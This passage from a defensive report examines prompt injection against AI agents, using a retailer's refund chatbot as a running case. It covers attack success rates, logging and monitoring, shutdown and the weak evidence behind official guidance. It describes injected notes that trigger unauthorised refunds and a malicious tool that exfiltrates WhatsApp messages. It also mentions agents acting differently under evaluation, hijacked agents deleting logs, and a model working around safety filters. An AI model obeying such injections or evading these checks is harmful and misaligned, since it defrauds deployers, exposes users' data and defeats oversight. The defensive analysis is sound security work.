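Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest attack success rate, 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's specific protections against prompt injection, so the finished products may do better. Nearly all the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 were against agents that operate a computer through its screen. For agents that call tools, as the retailer's chatbot does, the success rate was 0.0% even after 15 attempts.

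These are very good results, but they come from a fixed set of attacks, none of which was written for the models in the table. Anthropic made the comparison fairer by reporting only on models that had not been targets in the competitions, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than its rivals.

Attack success rates also depend heavily on the set of attacks used. In July, according to The Decoder, Anthropic reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test. By September the rate was 4.8%, after Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report. Anthropic had also begun testing with filters that sometimes pass a request to an older model, but it found that this did not weaken resistance to the attacks.

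The Fable 5.1 figures depend on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, so a few more would have changed them noticeably. Even a tiny success rate can matter if the attacker has many targets, and Anthropic points out that someone can send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes. At a rate of 0.1%, the attack would succeed in one of those inboxes on average. But the same model may well respond to the same text the same way each time, so the email could fail everywhere or work in hundreds of inboxes.

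For attackers who keep revising their text, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) offers a more useful measure, the share of scenarios in which a model withstands an attacker's first *k* attempts. The retailer would learn more from a supplier that published this share for 150 attempts than from one that published an average over old attacks.

### Is reliable validation possible?

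The six agencies doubt that current tests can establish that an agent is secure. In their May 2026 guidance, they warn that test results may change with minor differences in wording, vary between scenarios and only partly reflect real conditions. They write that these limits make reliable validation of agent security and system architectures "nearly impossible". They add that agents may behave differently during evaluation.

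The same guidance recommends using continuous evaluation to decide when to give an agent more access. The two statements are easier to reconcile if the retailer treats good and bad results differently, rather than taking a good result as proof that an agent is safe. Fifty unauthorised refund calls in 1,000 runs would be a sound reason to disconnect the refund tool. If there were none, the retailer would have reason to continue the trial but should keep its £500 daily cap.

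"Nearly impossible" also overstates the difficulty for the parts of the system that don't use a model. A programmer can call the refund tool directly with an order the warehouse has not received and check that it rejects the request. The retailer can therefore be much surer of its fixed rules than of the chatbot's resistance to persuasion.

### What to log

In his December 2025 post, David C advised deployers to work out what normal use looks like and what an attacker would want, then log enough to spot the difference. The logs may include everything the model reads and writes, its tool calls, and requests to other programs. In the espresso attack, only a log of the full prompt would reveal the hidden note.

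ASD's ACSC and its partners go further, advising organisations to monitor an agent's internal reasoning and changes to its access rights, and to compare what it says it will do with what it does. They also recommend using several independent monitoring systems and denying the agent write access to the logs, since a hijacked agent could otherwise delete the evidence. The NCSC's August 2026 advice adds that organisations should be able to attribute each action to a particular system or user, according to CIR Magazine. The retailer could do this by giving the chatbot its own account with the payment provider, so that nobody confuses its refunds with those made by staff.

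The agencies admit that comprehensive logs are large, repetitive and hard to interpret. A small shop will not read thousands of prompts a week, so it needs software to pick out a few events that deserve attention. It should keep the full prompts only as long as necessary, because they contain customers' names and addresses.

### Watching for failed calls

David C suggests failed calls to tools or other programs as one such event, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works, and the failures may reveal the early attempts. The espresso buyer's first note might make the chatbot request a refund with the wrong order number, and the second might make it request more than the purchase price. If the software alerts staff after two refused calls linked to the same customer, they can look at the account before the third note arrives.

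This works only if the tool's rules are strict enough to refuse improper calls. The retailer's original refund tool would have paid the espresso buyer without an error. Once the tool also checks the warehouse record, the same attack produces a refused call. That is a better warning sign than suspicious wording in an email, because it shows that the chatbot has already made a call it shouldn't have. Some refused calls will still be model errors rather than attacks, so staff should investigate before accusing anyone.

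Many failed attacks never reach a tool. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* reports that one judge found explicit refusals at the end of 68.4% of runs. A deployer that recorded only failed tool calls would miss these attempts, so it makes sense to search the chatbot's replies for refusals too.

An attacker could also refine a note on a rented model and send the retailer only the finished version. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on other models, the 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. The attacker would still have to learn which tools the chatbot has and what its refund tool accepts, and that probing could leave traces in the retailer's log. The NCSC's reasoning is therefore sound for attackers who practise on the target, but a log with no suspicious activity is poor evidence that nobody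 is attacking.

### Does monitoring catch injections?

There is little direct evidence of how well monitoring works. Neither David C nor the six agencies cite a measurement of how many injections it detects in live systems. A deployer can count the attacks it found but not the ones it missed, so it cannot calculate a detection rate from real incidents alone. The retailer could instead estimate its rate by planting harmless test injections in its own inbox at random times and recording how many its staff or software notice.

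The competition in late 2025 suggests that users may not notice an injection. Participants produced 8,648 successful attacks, nearly all of which had to leave no sign of the injection in the agent's final reply. Many products also display a history of tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these histories too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

Automated monitoring looks more promising. Anthropic runs detectors that examine the results of tool calls before its models act on them, and Claude Code adds the automated check on outgoing actions, so an attack there has to get past both. The earlier results for Claude Opus 4.6 suggest how much such protections can help. VentureBeat reported that safeguards reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, so attackers were still more likely than not to succeed. That test measured prevention, and a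 system that only alerts someone afterwards could do better or worse.

Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, and found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. Software can evidently find very rare events in a large volume of text, but the events it found here were not prompt injections, and the figure excludes any cases the monitoring missed.

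### Stopping the system

An alert is useful only if somebody can act on it. The six agencies want operators to be able to interrupt an agent mid-task, and recommend rules that automatically restrict its permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. CIR Magazine reports that the NCSC's interim advice calls for an emergency shutdown that lets an organisation quickly "pull the plug".

Like the approval rule for refunds, the shutdown should not depend on the system prompt. The retailer can cancel the chatbot's credentials with the payment provider and the order database, so further calls fail whatever the model writes. The agencies also recommend designing systems to keep partly working when something fails. For example, the chatbot could continue answering questions about descaling tablets while refund requests wait for staff.

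A quick response to alerts matters more for some tools than for others. If an attack on the refund tool begins at midnight and nobody sees the alert until eight, the daily cap limits the loss to £500, or £1,000 if the attack began just before midnight and the cap resets then. The look-up tool could leak thousands of addresses in the same eight hours, so it needs an automatic limit, such as a pause after 20 refused look-ups in an hour, and a low cap on successful look-ups.

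The agencies tell organisations to develop and test procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromised agent. A shop this size could run a simple test by asking whoever is on duty one Saturday to switch off refunds, and timing how long that takes, including finding the password.

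## What evidence the guidance rests on

The retailer can time how long it takes to switch off refunds, but most of the agencies' advice is harder to test. For much of it, the retailer has to rely on the agencies' reasons for recommending it, which vary a lot in strength.

### Five kinds of support

Some recommendations rest on controlled tests, in which researchers attack a system with and without a defence and compare the results. Others rest on designs that guarantee a result, such as a refund tool that refuses to refund any order the warehouse has not received back.

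Incidents, meaning attacks on real systems, prove that attackers can exploit a weakness, but they rarely show how common such attacks are. A researcher's demonstration proves less because it is not a real attack. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes a demonstration from April 2025, in which the company Invariant Labs connected a malicious tool to an assistant that could also use WhatsApp. The tool was presented as a source of random daily facts. It later changed its own description to instruct the assistant to send the user's messages to an attacker's number, through the WhatsApp tool the user had already approved. The demonstration showed that approving a tool once is not enough, but it did not show that criminals were using the trick.

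Much of the advice is practice carried over from other software. Least privilege, for example, has been used for decades, but it is unclear how well it transfers to LLMs. The rest is the judgement of experts who expect a measure to help but have no test to cite.

### What David C cites

David C's December 2025 post links to four research papers. The table compares his main advice with the sources he gives for it.

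| Claim or advice | What he links to | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, training and marking do not solve the problem | Nasr and colleagues | Controlled tests |
| Limit by design what the system can do | The CaMeL paper, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Design guarantees, with tests of CaMeL |
| Drop the model's privileges to those of the text's author | A discussion on X | Expert judgement |
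| Mark outside text | Hines and colleagues | Controlled tests, with simple attacks |
| Log activity and respond to failed tool calls | Nothing | Expert judgement |
| Teach developers about prompt injection | Nothing | Expert judgement |

David C bases his central claim, that prompt injection may never be fully prevented, mainly on his account of how LLMs work. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences in their tests, which fits that account but does not establish that every future defence will fail. David C thanks Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who has found injection flaws in many commercial products, for discussing the post with him.

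He explains why the problem matters by citing OWASP, a community of software security specialists that ranks prompt injection as the top risk to LLM applications. That ranking is a judgement of importance, not a count of attacks.

### What the six agencies cite

The May 2026 guidance on agents by ASD's ACSC and its partners ends with a list of 31 further resources. The agencies published 20 of these themselves, and most of the others are standards, frameworks and catalogues of threats. The only academic material they link to is from MIT and is about a general method for analysing failures in complex systems. They don't link to any experiments on prompt injection, although the NCSC co-wrote the guidance and David C had cited four relevant papers five months earlier.

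They also make factual claims without citing a source. For example, they write that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, so they recommend standard descriptions in neutral language. The claim is plausible and somebody has probably measured it, but a reader cannot find out how large the effect is or which models show it.

The guidance relies on five invented scenarios instead of real incidents. In one, agents that plan, retrieve information and carry out tasks keep handing vague jobs to each other until the system runs short of resources. One of them then picks a malicious tool, which feeds harmful instructions to the rest. In another, several agents approve a payment together, something goes wrong, and nobody can work out which agent caused it. These scenarios help designers see how a failure could develop, but not how likely it is.

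The agencies may have evidence they cannot publish, since several of them belong to intelligence services. Readers have no way to weigh it.

### One line of advice, repeated

Several of the official texts share a source. The November 2023 guidelines closely follow existing advice on secure software from the NCSC, NIST and CISA (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2023). According to the UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, officials based the draft code of practice on those guidelines. The ETSI standard, which David C's advice follows, was based on that code. The six agencies list the guidelines, the code and the standard among their further resources. If a retailer finds the same recommendation in all of these texts, they are therefore not independent confirmations of it.

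Carrying over established practice makes sense because most of a chatbot system is ordinary software. But Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems* describes an NCSC paper which argues that, although standard controls remain the foundation, weaknesses specific to machine learning often need dedicated measures that are not yet mature or widely deployed. Lancaster University's *Lancaster researchers identify ‘blind spots’ in AI security research* reports on a review of more than 9,100 sources published since 2020. The reviewers identified five gaps, including how LLMs change what a system needs to be secure by design, the principle the 2023 guidelines carried over.

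The UK government did publish research before it issued the code. *Research on the cyber security of AI*, a collection of surveys and literature reviews, came out before the change of government in July 2024. The government's *AI cyber security* presents this research, the guidelines and the call for views as the groundwork for the code. One of the reviews, *Study of Research and Guidance on the Cyber Security of AI* by Martinez del Rincon, Nowroozi and colleagues, covers both academic work and existing guidance. A literature review can help officials choose sensible requirements, but it does not test whether organisations that meet them are safer. The collection also predates CaMeL and the tests by Nasr and colleagues.

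BSI's 2025 guide also compiles public sources. A description published by Deutscher Präventionstag says the guide's basic measures "significantly enhance the security of LLM systems", but it mentions no test of their effect. It also warns that the measures' practical value depends strongly on the individual case, and that readers should do their own research to keep up. ANSSI also gives no guarantee for its guide.

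### What researchers have studied

The agencies could cite more research than they do, but the research does not cover all of their advice. In *A Systematic Literature Review on LLM Defenses Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreaking*, Correia, Achjian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 88 studies and sorted them using NIST's categories. They found no academic work in two categories, restrictions on use (such as limiting how many queries a user can send) and monitoring and response. For monitoring and response, they referred readers to NCSC guidelines. David C cites no research on monitoring either, so neither set of references leads to an experiment on it.

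Many of the 88 studies concern a different problem from the retailer's. The most common test attack, which 25 of them used, is a jailbreak that adds a string of apparent nonsense to a request so that the model will answer a harmful question. Correia and colleagues list specialised defences against indirect prompt injection among the neglected topics. They also found that many studies do not report how much a defence harms ordinary performance, and that differences in models, attacks and measures make the results hard to compare. An agency therefore could not soundly rank defences by their published success rates.

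### Injections on the public web

Several groups have searched for injections that people have planted where AI systems might read them. Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. It looked for familiar phrases such as "if you are an AI", used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and had people check the results. These checks were needed because most of the initial matches were harmless, and many came from articles about prompt injection.

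Much of what remained was not criminal. Some website owners told AI assistants to change their tone as a joke, or asked them to add useful context to a summary. Others told assistants to recommend their business or to stay away from the site. One site lured AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. Google found a small number of attempts to steal data, one of which was evidently the site owner's own experiment. It also found some commands to delete the files on a user's computer, but thought these were unlikely to work.

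The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google does not give the number of pages, so the increase could be dozens of pages or thousands. The security company Forcepoint ran a similar search. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. However, Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains, which suggests that some attackers share tools.

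Counts like these probably miss a lot. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), which also used Common Crawl, treats its results as a lower bound. Its method finds only known patterns in text, and a hostile site could show an injection to AI agents but a harmless page to the archive's crawler. The researchers tested whether the injections changed a model's summary of a page, but not whether they would make an agent act. This research also doesn't cover email, which the espresso buyer used to reach the retailer.

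Counting hidden text can also exaggerate the threat, because some projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, hide instructions for their own coding agents. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) examines hidden text addressed to AI on GitHub and separates attacks from other uses.

SmarterArticles reports a much steeper rise at the security company Check Point, whose detections of indirect injection grew about fivefold between March and May 2026, to almost 1% of all the prompts it observed. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts would produce about that many detections even with no attacks. The rise could reflect more attacks, a change in the detector, or a change in what customers connected to their models.

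### Losses

None of these searches measures harm, and the cases cited by official texts and the press are often demonstrations. The NCSC wrote in 2023 that "hundreds of examples" of prompt injection had been published, according to Professional Security. The Record's article on David C's post gave as examples the discovery of Bing's hidden instructions, the theft of secrets through GitHub's Copilot, and the manipulation of CV screening, which it described as theoretical. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited EchoLeak.

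The Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit, reports real cases in which attackers stole credentials and internal documents or got AI tools to take unauthorised actions. Its announcement, *New CIS Report Warns Prompt Injection Attacks Pose Growing Risk* (2026), does not identify any victims or quantify the losses.

Losses would be hard to count even if they were common. A shop might never notice the espresso buyer's fraud, or might record it as a false returns claim. A low number of confirmed losses could therefore mean either that attacks are rare or that many go undetected.

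### Do organisations that follow the advice fare better?

The most useful evidence would be a comparison between deployers who follow the advice and similar ones who do not. Neither David C nor the six agencies cite one. Surveys of adoption could measure how many organisations limit their chatbots' access, but not whether those organisations suffer less harm. The surveys in the UK government's collection are also too old to measure how many deployers have adopted the advice of 2025 and 2026.

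Such a comparison would need to be large if it counted losses. Suppose 2% of deployers who ignore the advice suffer a detected loss in a year, and the advice halves that to 1%. To have an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about this many deployers in each group:

7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With *p*₁ = 0.02 and *p*₂ = 0.01, that comes to about 2,300, or 4,600 in all.

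A cheaper study could send harmless test injections to consenting deployers and count how many chatbots obey. If 40% obeyed in one group and 20% in the other, about 80 deployers in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The study would measure resistance to the test attacks rather than losses, and fixed tests can miss attacks that an adaptive attacker would find, but it would still show whether the advice changes anything in practice.

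When researchers compare groups, the choice of groups matters as much as their size. A useful comparison is Cyber Essentials, a UK certification scheme that began in 2014 and asks organisations for five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, access control and malware protection. Researchers can compare the breaches or insurance claims of certified and uncertified firms, but the two groups differ in other ways.

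Suppose firms with a security specialist have a 1% chance of a breach each year and firms without one have a 5% chance, whether or not they are certified. If 80% of certified firms and 20% of uncertified firms employ a specialist, the breach rates are:

- Certified: 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%.
- Uncertified: 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 5% = 4.2%.

Certified firms would have 57% fewer breaches even though the certificate did nothing. Researchers could avoid this by offering randomly chosen firms free help with certification and comparing them with the rest.

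Even a sound result for Cyber Essentials would be weak evidence about prompt injection. It could support the general case for a short list of basic, checkable controls, and access control matters for chatbots too. But installing updates works because a supplier has fixed the flaw, and no supplier has a complete fix for prompt injection.

### Objections to the guidance

Some outside experts welcomed the early advice. In 2023, Kev Breen of the cyber training firm Immersive Labs told Professional Security that the NCSC was right to urge caution when building on LLMs. The later, longer documents are easier to criticise.

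One problem with the six agencies' guidance is its length. It recommends more than 100 practices for designing, developing, deploying and operating agents, and an appendix adds 18 prerequisites. About 60 of the practices are mainly for vendors and operators, and they are not ranked by priority. A small shop cannot adopt 60 practices at once, and it could easily work on cryptographic signatures while its refund tool still pays for goods that nobody has returned. The Center for Internet Security lists only six actions, including least privilege, human approval for high-impact changes and an inventory of what each AI tool can reach. BSI's baseline measures serve the same purpose.

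The advice can also be too general to act on. "Develop robust evaluation methods" sets a goal but gives no method. One defence is that specific advice goes out of date quickly. BCS's *Securing the age of AI*, an interview with GCHQ, makes the related point that nobody can test a system against every possible AI-driven attack, so secure design and basic hygiene matter most. That is a good reason to state broad principles, but guidance should still give an exact rule where one is available, such as a cap on refunds.

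Businesses may find the limit to low-risk tasks too restrictive. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, notes that securing agents involves trade-offs with usability and adds friction for users. The agencies accept these trade-offs and want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" for now. That is reasonable for a power station, but for a shop considering automatic refunds on £8 items, the efficiency may outweigh the risk.

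Whether the agencies are too slow depends on the kind of document. David C cited Nasr and colleagues within about two months of their paper's release, but the NSA published its paper on MCP 13 months after Invariant Labs demonstrated the WhatsApp attack, which relied on that protocol. Joint guidance takes longer because several agencies have to agree on the text. The NCSC's interim advice of August 2026 is a sensible compromise if the formal version follows and corrects any mistakes.

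### Open research problems

In October 2026, the NCSC announced a new AI chapter of its research problem book, a collection of questions it wants researchers to work on. Paul J and Brad A, who wrote the announcement, linked the chapter to how the latest AI is changing what both attackers and defenders can do.

The six agencies had themselves named several gaps in May. They said that information about threats to AI agents is still patchy. They acknowledge that two catalogues they recommend, MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's list for LLMs, focus on weaknesses of the model and may miss attacks unique to agents. They also want methods for analysing a whole system, since a system can fail because of how its components interact, even if each one works correctly.

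They ask for evaluations to use test sets that represent realistic deployments, and for organisations to share their results. Even a small retailer could help by publishing how many of its 1,000 test emails led to a refund call before and after it added each safeguard. Other shops would then have evidence from a system much like their own.
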